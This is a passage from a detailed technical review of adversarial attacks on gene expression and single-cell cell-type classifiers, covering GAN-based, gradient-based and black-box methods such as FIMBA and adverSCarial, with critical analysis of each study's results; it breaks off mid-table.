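In all these studies except the patch attack, the altered input still had to look like the original. An early attack on gene expression classifiers did not require this. Targonski, Shealy and colleagues (2019), in *Cellular State Transformations Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, adapted AdvGAN, an image attack that Chaowei Xiao and colleagues had introduced in 2018. PGD and similar attacks search for a new perturbation for each input, whereas AdvGAN trains a network, the generator, to produce a perturbation for any input in a single pass. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell altered inputs from real ones, while the generator learns to produce altered inputs that the discriminator classifies as real. The pair is called a generative adversarial network (GAN). "Adversarial" refers to training the two networks against each other, and most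 GANs have nothing to do with adversarial examples.

The data came from two large collections of bulk RNA sequencing. GTEx contains 11,688 samples from 53 kinds of human tissue, and The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) covers 11,092 patients with 33 types of tumour. Targonski and colleagues scaled each gene so that its values ran from 0 to 1. Of the more than 50,000 genes, they chose only from the 4,386 in the Hallmark collection, which consists of 50 sets of genes that each represent a known biological process. The classifier they attacked was a simple network with layers of 1,024, 512 and 128 units.

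For a profile x, the generator produces a perturbation G(x) with one number between −1 and 1 for each gene. The altered profile is x_adv = x + G(x), with any value below 0 or above 1 moved back to that limit. Since a change of 1 covers a gene's whole range, the generator may switch any gene fully on or off. Training minimises the sum of four terms:

- L_GAN, which is small when the discriminator mistakes altered profiles for real ones;
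- L_adv = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ f(x_adv)ᵢ − f(x_adv)ₜ, 0 ), where f gives the classifier's scores and t is the target tissue. This is Carlini and Wagner's objective, and it reaches zero once no other tissue scores higher than the target;
- L_norm = ‖G(x)‖₂, the size of the perturbation;
- L_td = |x_adv − r_t|, the L1 distance between the altered profile and an artificial profile r_t, which the program draws at random from a normal distribution with the target tissue's mean and covariance.

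An image attack is usually designed to stay close to the original, whereas the last term, L_td, pulls the profile towards typical members of the target class. As the formulas stand, this pull is much stronger than L_norm, the penalty on the size of the change. Suppose the source and target differ by 0.3 in each of the 4,386 genes. Closing the whole gap adds about 20 to L_norm, because an L2 norm grows only with the square root of the number of genes. The same change can lower L_td by as much as 1,300, because an L1 distance adds up the differences gene by gene.

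The table shows how often the classifier assigned altered GTEx samples to the target tissue.

| Genes used | Number of genes | Target tissue | Classified as target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog signalling | 36 | tibial nerve | 100 |
| Peroxisome | 107 | spinal cord | 100 |
| Apoptosis | 161 | lung | 99.9 |
| E2F targets | 200 | coronary artery | 99.8 |
| All Hallmark genes | 4,386 | thyroid | 100 |
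| All Hallmark genes | 4,386 | heart, left ventricle | 100 |

These rates cover samples from the whole data set, including the 80% of each class used to train the generator. Even so, the attack clearly worked, and about equally well with 36 genes as with 4,386.

### The heart-muscle example

Targonski and colleagues worried that the generator might be making senseless changes that merely got the classifier to output the target tissue. They first plotted the profiles with t-SNE, which places similar profiles close together in two dimensions. The altered samples fell among real samples of the target tissue.

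They then looked at which genes had changed. They passed one random sample from each of the 53 tissues through the generator they had trained to produce left-ventricle heart muscle, and listed the 20 genes that increased most and the 20 that decreased most in each sample. If the lists had never overlapped, each direction would have produced 1,060 different genes. Only 85 genes appeared among the increases, compared with 642 among the decreases. The generator raised much the same genes whatever the starting tissue, but the genes it lowered varied with the tissue.

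The 20 genes with the largest increases were enriched for functions such as muscle contraction, and many had links to inherited heart disease. Most of the genes with the largest decreases had known roles in the source tissue.

A harder test used tissues that differ less. The generator started from healthy kidney samples in TCGA and produced profiles of three types of kidney cancer. For all three, it lowered the expression of genes that are normally active in the kidney. The genes whose expression it raised differed between the cancers. Many of those raised for clear cell carcinoma respond to low oxygen, while those raised for chromophobe carcinoma included genes that an oestrogen receptor switches on.

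Targonski and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a biologically meaningful change of state. They explain that the perturbations did not need to be small, because moving from one tissue to another may require a large shift in expression. They wanted to find the genes that separate two states and had little interest in "meaninglessly fooling a neural network".

### Whether the classifier was wrong

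The same paper concludes that neural networks for RNA sequencing data are "indeed vulnerable to adversarial attacks". The two conclusions are hard to reconcile. If the generator has really turned a brain profile into a heart profile, "heart" is a reasonable answer. It is wrong only if the label must match the tissue that was originally sampled, and by that standard even the best possible classifier would fail. A 100% success rate is therefore little evidence that the classifier has a weakness.

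A version of the attack without L_td and with a strict limit on each gene would have been more informative. Targonski and colleagues mention that adding L_td made their results much more realistic, which suggests that the profiles resembled the target tissue less without it. If those profiles still fooled the classifier, they would have been closer to true adversarial examples, but Targonski and colleagues report no success rates for the attack without L_td.

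The biological interpretation has a similar gap. L_td rewards the generator for approaching the average heart profile, so the generator would raise the expression of genes that are unusually active in the heart even if the classifier had learned nothing useful about them. Subtracting each sample from the average heart profile might have produced much the same list of genes. Without that comparison, the 85 genes may only reflect how heart muscle differs from other tissues.

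### One patient's tumour

A year later, Targonski, Bender and colleagues (2020) applied the generator to medicine in *Cellular State Transformations Using Deep Learning for Precision Medicine Applications*. Researchers usually find the genes involved in a cancer by comparing many tumours with many healthy samples, which shows what is typical but not what is unusual about one person's tumour. After training on many other profiles, the generator can start from a single one.

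The patient was a 59-year-old man with papillary kidney cancer whose left kidney had been removed. Targonski and colleagues trained the generator to turn kidney gene expression profiles into healthy ones and applied it to the profile of his tumour. They then selected the genes whose change differed from the average by more than two standard deviations. Of 18,368 genes, they selected 444 that the generator had lowered, which suggests that these were too active in the tumour, and 418 that it had raised, which suggests that these were not active enough.

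They also gave the generator the patient's healthy kidney sample and asked it to produce a healthy profile. The changes were much smaller, as they should be if the generator mainly alters what separates the two states. The 2019 study had no such control.

They then repeated the analysis on five more patients and compared the results with DESeq2, a standard statistical method for finding genes whose activity differs between groups. Across 236 papillary tumours and 61 healthy samples, DESeq2 found 4,001 genes that were more active in the tumours and 2,862 that were less active. The table shows the share of the generator's genes that DESeq2 also found. The last column gives a rough estimate of the share expected by chance, assuming DESeq2 tested the same 18,368 genes and the generator picked genes at random.

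| Genes the generator selected | Also found by DESeq2, six patients (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Less active in the tumour | 64.1 to 85.2 | 16 |
| More active in the tumour | 13.5 to 39.4 | 22 |

The agreement on less active genes is strong. Kidney tumours evidently lose many of the same functions, and the generator detects this from one sample. Targonski and colleagues attribute the poor agreement on more active genes to differences between patients, since each tumour may switch on different genes. That is possible, but for two of the six patients the overlap was no higher than chance, which noise would also produce. In the first patient, genes for making keratin, the protein of skin and hair, and for detecting smells were among those overrepresented. A second sample from the same tumour would help to distinguish differences between patients from noise, because noise should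 not produce the same genes twice.

GANs have since become more common in this field, but mostly for another purpose. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks for Omics Data*, a 2026 review, researchers increasingly use them to enlarge small training sets with artificial profiles. In one case, adding such profiles to 50 real samples raised the accuracy of predicting a sample's tissue of origin from 70% to 94%.

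### Gradient attacks on single cells

Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023), in *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, stayed closer to the methods used on images. They attacked cell-type classifiers with FGSM and PGD, which limit how much each gene's expression value can change and include no term that moves the expression profile towards another cell type.

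They began with simulated data, for which they knew both the correct cell types and the genes that determine them. They used SERGIO, a program that simulates how genes regulate one another, to generate expression profiles for 2,700 cells of nine types, with 1,200 genes each. A network trained on these cells reached 98.2% accuracy.

Image researchers have customary values of ε, but nobody had established one for gene expression. Sadria and colleagues looked for a value that clearly lowered the classifier's accuracy but left the structure of the data intact. They judged the structure by eye from UMAP plots, which are similar to t-SNE plots. With FGSM, values between 1 and 1.2 met both conditions, while 3.2 visibly disrupted the groups of cells. The paper describes the data as scaled, so an ε of 1.2 probably allows each gene's value to change by up to 1.2 standard deviations.

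Nine visible groups on a map are weak evidence that the altered cells kept their true labels, because individual cells could still have come to resemble another type more than their own. The data were simulated, so SERGIO could have produced many more cells of each type, and comparing the altered profiles with these would have shown which type each one fitted best. Without such a check, some of the classifier's "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

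FGSM and PGD lowered the classifier's accuracy to as little as 30%. Sadria and colleagues then combined the 2,700 original cells with 2,700 adversarial ones, kept the correct labels, and retrained the classifier on all 5,400. Its accuracy under attack rose to almost 100%. They obtained a similar improvement after removing 75 to 85% of the cells of three types, so the method also seemed to work when some types were rare.

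### The retrained network and its old attacks

An accuracy of almost 100% under attack is far higher than any achieved with CIFAR-10 images. Cell types may be easier to separate than small photographs, especially if they are simulated. The way Sadria and colleagues built the training set could also explain the result.

They computed the adversarial cells once, using the original classifier's gradient, whereas adversarial training normally recomputes the examples as the network changes. The paper describes no new attack computed against the retrained classifier. A retrained network can score well on old adversarial examples simply because they exploit weaknesses of the original network.

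The retrained network may also have learned to recognise the attack. FGSM moves every gene's value up or down by the maximum amount allowed. If a classifier is close to linear, the pattern of ups and downs is nearly the same for all cells of one type, because it depends mostly on the classifier's weights. The pattern is conspicuous across 1,200 genes, and a network trained on attacked cells can learn to predict the correct label from it. Mądry and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting in image networks trained on FGSM examples.

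Two tests would distinguish between these possibilities. One is to run PGD against the retrained network, with enough steps and several random starting points. The other is to train a second network only on unaltered cells, from a different random start, and test it on the old adversarial cells. If it also classified many of them correctly, part of the recovery would not be due to adversarial training. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn to label a known set of altered cells, but not whether it would withstand an attacker who adapts.

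### Recovering the genes that matter

The paper's main claim is about interpretability, the ability to tell which inputs a model relies on. Biologists often care more about those inputs than about the predicted label, because the genes that identify a cell type may also explain how it develops.

A linear classifier illustrates why adversarial training might help. Suppose that a gene has an average value of d in one cell type and −d in the other, and that the classifier gives it the weight w. If w has the right sign, the gene moves the score in the correct direction by |w|·|d| on average. An attacker who may change the gene by ε can move the score back by |w|·ε. Under attack, the gene's contribution is therefore

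|w| · ( |d| − ε ),

which is negative whenever |d| is smaller than ε. Ordinary training makes use of thousands of genes with small differences, because together they improve accuracy. Adversarial training makes those genes a liability and favours the few with large differences. Tsipras and colleagues described the same choice between one strong feature and many weak ones. Sadria and colleagues offer a more general suggestion, that adversarial training keeps a network's gradients closer to the directions in which real data vary.

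To test the claim, they built 65 key genes into the simulated data and counted how many of them each interpretability method recovered. They used six methods:

- saliency maps, which take the gradient of the model's output with respect to each gene;
- activation maximisation, which searches for the profile that produces the strongest response;
- LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on slightly altered copies of a cell;
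- three versions of SHAP, which divide the credit for a prediction among the genes.

They then combined the results into a consensus score, which is the number of methods, out of six, that rank a gene in their top 20 for a given cell type.

For most cell types, the methods found more of the key genes with the adversarially trained network than with the ordinary one, and the consensus score did so for almost all types. The individual methods differed considerably in how well they worked. The main text gives no overall figure for the gain. Sadria and colleagues acknowledge that the methods can pick the wrong genes when the data are noisy or several genes rise and fall together, and can miss genes whose influence is subtle.

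Because the key genes are known in advance, this result, unlike the claim of robustness, does not depend on how the retrained network would perform against a new attack. But it does not show that adversarial perturbations were responsible. The retrained network was trained on twice as many cells, and the study did not include a network trained on the same number of cells with random noise.

That control matters because of earlier work on DNA. In 2019, Peter Koo and colleagues trained networks on artificial DNA sequences containing motifs, short patterns that regulatory proteins recognise. They knew where the motifs were, so they could check whether importance scores for individual letters identified them. Deeper networks made better predictions, but their scores revealed the motifs less clearly. Adversarial training improved the scores, but so did random noise and ordinary regularisation,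 which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. The benefit was greatest with small data sets. If the same is true of gene expression data, methods that need less computation than adversarial training might recover as many key genes.

### Brain and pancreas cells

Sadria and colleagues also used real data on 3,001 genes in 18,231 cells of 14 types from the developing mouse hippocampus. PGD again reduced the classifier's accuracy, and adversarial training again raised it. The researchers then calculated consensus scores for the retrained network, this time from each method's top 150 genes. Because real data come without a list of correct key genes, they searched the literature for the highest-scoring genes. Of these 59 genes, 50 had a known role in the cell type in question or in the development of neurons.

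They compared these genes with the results of differential expression analysis, which tests one gene at a time. The two approaches shared half of their top 100 genes for astrocytes, a type of support cell, and about a third for the cells that line blood vessels. According to the text, the new approach alone found 50 of the 59 highest-scoring genes, but the accompanying table marks only 18 genes this way. The repeated figure of 50 is probably a mistake.

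A gene can score highly for a cell type without being active in it. For microglia, the immune cells of the brain, the top five genes include the well-known markers *P2ry12* and *Hexb*, but also *Nrgn*, a gene best known from neurons. A classifier can use the absence of a neuronal gene as evidence that a cell is not a neuron. Absence probably also served as evidence in the results for 2,531 cells from the pancreas of mouse embryos. The gene for glucagon, the hormone that alpha cells produce, ranked highly for alpha cells, but also for beta and delta cells, which produce other hormones.

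The top genes from the hippocampus were also rich in nervous system functions, and those from the pancreas in hormone-related functions. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the analysis was already limited to genes that vary between cells of the tissue, and almost any selection from such genes would be rich in that tissue's functions. A fair comparison would use only the genes the classifier received and include both the ordinary and retrained networks.

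### Two published classifiers

Finally, Sadria and colleagues attacked two classifiers based on published work, without trying to defend them. One came from a study of the Allen Brain Map, a collection of human brain data. They rebuilt its network with the original design and settings and trained it on part of a dataset of 15,603 cells, with 13,944 genes and 75 cell types. The network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cells and false alarms, was high for every cell type before the FGSM attack and fell steeply for all 75 afterward. A few easily confused types are unlikely to explain such a broad failure. The main text does not give the ε used, so the result cannot be compared with attacks on other models.

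The other was SingleCellNet, a tool for assigning cell types, which they trained on reference data from mouse lungs and tested on cells from a separate lung study. The attack again caused many more errors, but in a modified version of the tool. The published version uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Its output changes only in jumps, as a gene's value crosses a threshold, so FGSM and PGD have no gradient to follow. Sadria and colleagues therefore replaced this central part of the tool with a support vector machine. Testing the published version would require an attack that needs no gradient.

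## Attacks on gene expression classifiers without gradients, 2024 to 2025

SingleCellNet uses a random forest, so Sadria and colleagues had no gradient to follow when attacking it. Many other cell-type classifiers pose a similar problem. Fievet and colleagues point out that most cell-type classifiers are not neural networks. Some are random forests or other collections of decision trees, some are support vector machines or statistical models, and some compare each cell with a list of known marker genes.

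If a decision tree tests whether a gene's value is above 1.5, raising the value from 0.8 to 0.9 does not change the tree's output. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. A support vector machine has a gradient, but a published tool may combine several of these machines and return only a label and a score. An attacker who sees only those outputs has to estimate the gradient or attack without one.

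### Copying a model's own mistakes

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024), in *FIMBA*, presented a black-box attack on gene expression classifiers whose name stands for Feature Importance Black-Box Attack. The attacker needs labelled profiles like those the model learned from. The attack has four steps:

1. Give the model labelled profiles and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Rank the genes by how much they influence the model's predictions.
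3. For the profile under attack, find the most similar profile among the mistakes.
4. Take the k most influential genes and move their values towards those of that neighbour. Leave all other genes alone.

The ranking uses SHAP values. Write f(S) for the model's prediction when it knows only the genes in the set S, and m for the number of genes. The SHAP value of gene j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · ( f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ),

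where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The value is the average difference that gene j makes, over all the orders in which the model could learn the genes' values. For example, suppose a model has two genes and predicts 0.5 when it knows neither, 0.7 when it knows only A, 0.6 when it knows only B, and 0.9 when it knows both. Gene A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. Gene B's is 0.15, and the two add up to the total rise of 0.4. The number of sets doubles with each extra gene, so for most models software has to estimate the values. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi found that the ranking hardly varied from sample to sample and that ten samples were enough to compute it.

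The last step takes equally spaced points between a gene's value in the profile under attack and its value in the neighbour. If these values are −0.6 and 0.3, ten points give −0.6, −0.5, and so on up to 0.3. The attack uses the last point or the one before it (the description allows either reading), so it practically copies the neighbour's values for the chosen genes into the profile under attack.

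This design is more likely to preserve a profile's true class than the earlier attack by Targonski and colleagues, which pulled profiles towards a typical member of the wrong class. To attack a tumour profile, it can move the profile towards a false negative, meaning another tumour that the model mistakes for healthy tissue. Because both profiles come from tumours, a mixture of the two has a good chance of still being one. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also tried moving profiles towards correctly classified members of the opposite class. This variant was especially effective against one of their tree models, but it could easily change the true class as well as the model's prediction.

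### Tumours and COVID-19

The first data set combined TCGA and GTEx, which Targonski and colleagues had used, with TARGET, a collection of childhood cancers. It contained 10,506 tumour samples and 8,167 healthy ones. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi reduced more than 60,000 genes to about 2,880 by removing rare genes and keeping the most variable. They describe their subject as single-cell sequencing, but the data in this set are bulk.

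The COVID-19 data do come from single cells. They are a random sample of 50,000 cells, with 2,000 genes each, from 116,314 lung cells taken from 19 people who had died of COVID-19 and seven who had not. The classifier had to decide whether a cell came from a patient with the disease. The paper describes a random split into training and test data, with no separation by patient, so cells from one person could be in both sets. A model could then score well by learning to recognise the 26 people rather than the disease.

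Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi ran five models on both data sets: a random forest of 100 trees; XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones; a convolutional network; ResNet18; and a small vision transformer. The last three normally take images as input, so the genes of each profile were arranged in a grid as close to square as possible, such as 40 by 50 for 2,000 genes. Neighbouring genes in the grid may be unrelated. *SafeGenes* (2025) groups the study with attacks on conventional models, as distinct from large pretrained ones.

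### The accuracy curves

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi attacked 1,000 samples and plotted accuracy against the number of genes changed. Changing a single gene never reduced accuracy much. Accuracy fell more sharply after about 400 genes, which is 14% of the genes in the tumour data and 20% in the COVID-19 data. The three deep models kept losing accuracy as the attack changed more genes. The two tree models were more robust, and their accuracy levelled off after 500 to 600 genes on the tumour data and 800 to 1,250 on the COVID-19 data.

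FIMBA's accuracy figures appear only in these curves. A separate table compares four established attacks but leaves out FIMBA, so the claim that FIMBA beats other black-box attacks depends on values read off a graph. The table below gives the percentage accuracy that remained after each established attack.

| Data and attack | Random forest | XGBoost | ResNet18 | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
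|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, FGSM | – | – | 8.1 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| Tumours, Auto-PGD | – | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12.1 |
| Tumours, ZOO | 99.4 | 97.3 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Tumours, pixel attack | 99.2 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| COVID-19, FGSM | – | – | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| COVID-19, Auto-PGD | – | – | 0.1 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| COVID-19, ZOO | 97.4 | 99.2 | 91.6 | 78.2 | 88.9 |
| COVID-19, pixel attack | 97.9 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 90.2 | 96.8 |

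The white-box attacks FGSM and Auto-PGD (a version of PGD used in AutoAttack) brought the accuracy of most of the deep models close to zero. However, their budget was very large. The data ran from −1 to 1 and ε was 0.5, so the attacks could move every gene by a quarter of its full range, whereas the usual budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is about 3% of the range. A few extreme samples can also stretch a gene's range, so that a quarter of it may exceed the usual difference between a tumour and healthy tissue. These results show that the deep models can fail, but give little evidence about whether they are as sensitive as image classifiers.

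The table's figure of 32.3% for the transformer's accuracy under Auto-PGD on the COVID-19 data looks wrong. Auto-PGD takes many steps, yet single-step FGSM reduced the accuracy to 0.1% within the same budget. Athalye and colleagues listed this pattern among the signs of a masked gradient, but unsuitable settings could also produce it. Either way, the transformer's true robust accuracy at this budget is at most 0.1%.

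Two black-box attacks, ZOO and the pixel attack, mostly failed, for different reasons in different models. ZOO estimates gradients by making tiny changes to the input, and these almost never change a tree's output. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports the same for models that detect phishing links and network intrusions. ZOO barely affected XGBoost there, but the perturbations were degenerate, so the result does not show that the model could withstand a suitable attack. The deep gene expression classifiers do have gradients, and Auto-PGD found adversarial examples for them within its budget. On images, ZOO succeeded almost as often as a white-box attack. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi had altered some of the attacks to make them faster, and ZOO may have stopped too early or searched too close to the original profiles.

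### Hiding the changes

To test whether choosing genes carefully mattered, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also changed random genes to random values between −1 and 1. This also lowered accuracy severely, and it lowered the tree models' accuracy much more than the careful attack did. They argue that the careful attack is better because it is harder to detect.

The study's evidence comes from a method for detecting altered pictures. The study treated the list of expression values as a signal, like a sound recording, and calculated the strength of each frequency. It then compared the spectra of the original and altered data using SSIM, a similarity measure that is 1 for identical images. The careful attack scored between 0.89 and 0.91 on the tumour data and between 0.75 and 0.99 on the COVID-19 data, while the random attack never scored above 0.05. These scores are averages, and for the random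 forest's false negatives in the COVID-19 data, the careful attack scored only 0.095.

A spectrum is also an odd way to examine gene expression, because it depends on the order in which the genes are listed. FIMBA leaves a trace that can be found without one. ResNet18 still had an accuracy of 99.5% on the tumour data after ZOO, so it can have misclassified only about 30 of the roughly 6,000 test samples. Those misclassified samples are the only neighbours available, so hundreds of altered profiles would share nearly the same values for hundreds of genes.

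Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses profiles and generates new ones, to produce "poisoned" profiles that an attacker could insert into public data sets. The network generated 1,000 profiles in about 45 seconds. The researchers compared the poisoned profiles with real ones, obtaining structural similarity (SSIM) values of 0.545 and 0.406, but did not train a classifier on them, so the harm such poisoning would do is unknown.

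### Changing a whole group of cells

In January 2024, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi published what they believed was the first black-box attack on gene expression data. Bioconductor, a public collection of software for biologists, had already added the package adverSCarial in version 3.18, released on 25 October 2023 (Bioconductor, 2023). Fievet and colleagues published a full study using adverSCarial in 2025.

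The package works with any classifier that takes a table of expression values and returns a cell type with a score. It attacks a cluster, a group of similar cells that analysts label together, by changing a gene's expression value in all the cells at once. A successful attack therefore changes the label of the whole cluster, and the results are counts of label changes, not shares of individual cells. Users can choose from several modifications.

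| Modification | New value of the gene | Imitates |
|---|---|---|
| perc1 | its 1st percentile in the data set | a gene switched off |
| perc99 | its 99th percentile in the data set | a gene switched on |
| decile+N or decile−N | N tenths higher or lower in the ranking of its values | a gradual rise or fall |
| random | a random value between its minimum and maximum | noise |
| positive or negative aberrant | plus or minus 100,000 times the maximum | a processing error |

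Users can add their own modifications, such as one that imitates how sequencing misses some molecules. The factor of 100,000 comes from the published study, while the package manual gives 10,000. Both values are far outside what a cell could produce.

Switching a gene off with perc1 or on with perc99 can change the data very little. Most entries in single-cell data are zeros, so a gene is often already off before perc1 is applied. If fewer than 1% of all cells express a gene, its 99th percentile is also zero, so perc99 leaves it off in nearly every cell.

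Fievet and colleagues tested five classifiers:

- scType, which scores each cell against a database of genes that should be active or inactive in each cell type;
- CHETAH, which compares a cell with reference cells, first choosing between broad groups and then between narrower ones;
- scAnnotatR, which has one support vector machine for each cell type and receives a short list of genes selected beforehand;
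- scRF, a random forest of 500 trees;
- scMLP, a neural network with layers of 128 and 64 units.

Other researchers had published the first three classifiers as tools for biologists. Fievet and colleagues built the last two themselves, so those results apply to a typical random forest and a typical neural network rather than to software already in use.

The experiments used four data sets. One was the standard set of 2,700 blood cells. Two others had about 10,000 cells each and came from breast cancer that had spread, in one patient to a lymph node in the armpit and in another to the liver. The fourth had 10,790 cells from the developing kidneys of six fetuses. To compare classifiers, the experiments used half of each data set for training and the other half for testing.

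### Finding one gene among 20,000

The single-gene attack looks for every gene that alone can change a cluster's label. A typical data set has about 20,000 genes, and most classifiers need at least ten seconds to label a cluster, so testing the genes one at a time would take at least 55 hours.

adverSCarial divides the genes into 100 groups instead and changes all the genes of a group together. If the label stays the same, it discards the group. If the label changes, it splits the group in half, tests the halves, and continues until it reaches a single gene. Fievet and colleagues put the number of runs needed to find one gene at 100 + log₂(20,000), or about 114, which takes 19 minutes.

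The second term is the number of halvings for the complete list, but the search halves a group of only 200 genes. That takes eight rounds of two runs each, one for each half, so the total is 116 runs and the estimate hardly changes. In practice the search was often slower. With scType on an ordinary laptop, it took 4 minutes for a cluster of 72 blood cells, but 4 hours for 1,325 kidney cells, in which it found two genes. Each additional gene requires its own series of halvings, and large clusters take longer to modify and classify.

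The shortcut works only if a gene that can change the label by itself still does so when all the other genes in its group change too. Fievet and Hergalant (2025), in the package manual, *adverSCarial, generate and analyze the vulnerability of scRNA-seq classifier to adversarial attacks*, warn that one gene's change can compensate for another's. Suppose that switching on gene A raises the score for "monocyte" by 5 and switching on gene B lowers it by 5. If A and B are in the same group, the label stays the same and the search discards both, although A alone would have changed the label. The search starts with 100 groups to make this less likely, since smaller groups contain fewer genes that could cancel each other out. The risk should be greatest for classifiers such as scType, which count some genes for a cell type and others against it. The search can therefore return a count of zero even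 when some genes could change the label by themselves.

Conversely, a group of genes may change the label when neither of its halves does, because the effect depends on genes from both. The search then ends without a result for that group, which only wastes time.

### One gene against five classifiers

Fievet and colleagues first attacked scType on the complete set of blood cells. An average of one gene per cluster changed the cluster's label when switched off, and an average of 11.9 did when switched on. Positive aberrant values changed the label for 151 genes, and negative ones for about 31.

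In the best-known case, switching on the gene *ICAM1* made scType relabel the naive B cells as endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. *ICAM1* codes for a protein that helps cells stick together. Both endothelial cells and activated B cells make this protein, and every other gene kept the value measured in B cells. The data set consists of blood cells, and none are labelled as endothelial. The correct label is therefore very likely still "B cell", which makes this one of the most convincing adversarial examples in gene expression data.

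Some successful single-gene attacks reflect real biology rather than a classifier's mistake. In the package tutorial, *adverSCarial, generate and analyze the vulnerability of scRNA-seq*, Fievet says a single-gene attack reveals a problem when biology does not link the gene to the change of cell type. Fievet attacks a simple marker-based classifier, excluding well-known marker genes to prevent trivial successes. Switching on *PF4* changes the classification of a cluster of three dendritic cells to platelets. But *PF4* encodes platelet factor 4, which platelets make in large amounts, so the search had found a genuine marker that was missing from the list of exclusions.

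The comparison of all five classifiers used nine cell types from the blood data. The table shows the total number of successful single-gene attacks across the cell types.

| Classifier | Up by five deciles | Switched on or off | Aberrant values |
|---|---|---|---|
| scType (marker lists) | 7 | 185 | over 1,500 |
| CHETAH (hierarchy) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| scAnnotatR (support vector machines) | 0 | 6 | 80 |
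| scRF (random forest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| scMLP (neural network) | 0 | 0 | about 200,000 |

The random forest resisted every single-gene attack because of its design. Each split in a tree considers 117 genes picked at random from about 13,700, so any one gene appears in only some of the 500 trees and can rarely overturn the majority. Extreme values have no extra effect, because each split treats all values on the same side of its threshold alike.

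A neural network multiplies each input by a weight, so a huge value can have a huge effect even if its weight is small. If a gene normally reaches at most 5 and has a weight of 0.001, it adds at most 0.005 to a unit's total. At 100,000 times its maximum, it adds 500 and outweighs the other inputs. There were about 247,000 possible attacks of this kind, one for each combination of about 13,700 genes, nine cell types and two signs, and roughly four in five succeeded.

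Software can easily prevent the network's failures under aberrant values by rejecting any value outside the possible range before classification, as Fievet and colleagues recommend. The altered profiles are closer to nonsense inputs than to adversarial examples, because no cell could have produced them. When the changes stayed within the range of the data, changing a single gene never caused the network to misclassify a cell. scType showed the opposite pattern, and its 185 failures with realistic values are the more serious finding.

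Fievet and colleagues suggest that successful attacks can also reveal which genes a model relies on. Switching off *RPS27* made scAnnotatR label naive CD4 T cells as memory CD4 T cells, and these two cell types do express the gene at different levels. Changing *CAMKK2* made the neural network classify CD8 T cells as monocytes, although a standard test found no significant difference in the gene's expression (p = 0.21). If that attack used an aberrant value, as the counts in the table suggest, it reveals little about *CAMKK2*, because changing most other genes would have worked too.

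### Changing nearly everything

The max-change attack searches for the largest set of genes that it can modify without changing the label. Fievet and colleagues call the genes it must leave unmodified the cluster's signature. The attack cannot test every possible set, because n genes have 2ⁿ subsets. Instead, it splits the genes in half and modifies one half. If the label stays the same, it adds these genes to those it has already accepted and tests the combined set. If the label changes in either test, it splits the half again. The second test is essential because, as Fievet and Hergalant note, two genes that do not change the label separately often change it together. Genes accepted early can rule out later ones, so another order might produce a different, possibly shorter, signature.

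scType still labelled the naive B cells correctly after the attack had switched on 99.5% of all genes. Only nine genes had to stay as they were. Nine is 0.5% of about 1,800, so the percentage probably refers to a preselected set of variable genes and not to all 13,700. In the later test on half of the cells, the signature for B cells had 27 genes. Some of the genes "switched on" may also have stayed at zero because so few cells express them.

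Even so, the result shows that scType is insensitive to changes that matter, the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues found in image networks. A cell with almost all of these genes at their highest usual level is no longer recognisable as a B cell, and probably could not exist. A good classifier would leave it unlabelled, but scType still labelled it a B cell because it scores a cell only on the genes in its database.

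For each of the five classifiers, Fievet and colleagues found at least one combination of cluster and modification in which the attack could change every gene in every cell without changing the label. CHETAH, for example, still recognised a cluster of malignant liver cells after the attack had switched on all their genes. The researchers had set CHETAH's confidence threshold to 0.01, which lets it assign a type at low confidence, and a stricter setting might have produced fewer such results. Signatures could also be long. In the lymph node data, the attack had to leave 793 genes unchanged to preserve CHETAH's label and 4,506 to preserve the random forest's.

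Plots of the cells did not reliably reveal the attacks. After max-change attacks on the cancer data, heat maps no longer showed the pattern typical of the cell type. But on a UMAP plot of the blood data, the altered B cells still formed a separate group. The attack gives every cell in the cluster the same new values, so the cells remain similar to one another even when they no longer resemble B cells.

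### Estimating a slope, gene by gene

The third attack, cluster-based gradient descent (CGD), comes closest to the methods used on images. It goes through the genes one at a time, starting with those that best distinguish the cell types. For each gene, it raises the value x in a cell to

(1 + α·sign(x))·x + ε

and measures how the classifier's scores change. The slope is the change in the score of the cluster's second most likely type minus the change in the score of its current type. If the slope is positive, raising the gene favours the second type, and the attack keeps the increase. If it is negative, the attack lowers the gene instead:

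x_new = (1 + α·sign(x)·sign(slope))·x + ε·sign(slope).

If the slope is zero, the gene keeps its value. The attack stops when the classifier labels the cluster as the second type. ε is the size of an added step, not a limit on the whole perturbation. With α = ε = 0.5, a value of 2 rises to 3.5 or falls to 0.5, and a zero rises to 0.5 or falls to −0.5.

Unlike ZOO, CGD measures the effect of a step as large as the one it will take, so it can cross a tree's threshold and measure the resulting jump in the output. This is why it also works on random forests. Fievet and colleagues found that ε alone was enough to attack all four classifiers they could test this way, which did not include CHETAH. Using α alone, they could not change the label given by the forest or the neural network, even with 500 genes. This may be because α multiplies expression values and so leaves zeros unchanged.

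With α = ε = 1, the attack on a cluster of monocytes changed 4 genes to mislead scType, 9 for scAnnotatR, 290 for the random forest and 296 for the neural network. The next table shows the counts for four other clusters.

| Cluster | scAnnotatR, α = ε = 0.5 | scMLP, α = ε = 0.5 | scMLP, α = ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
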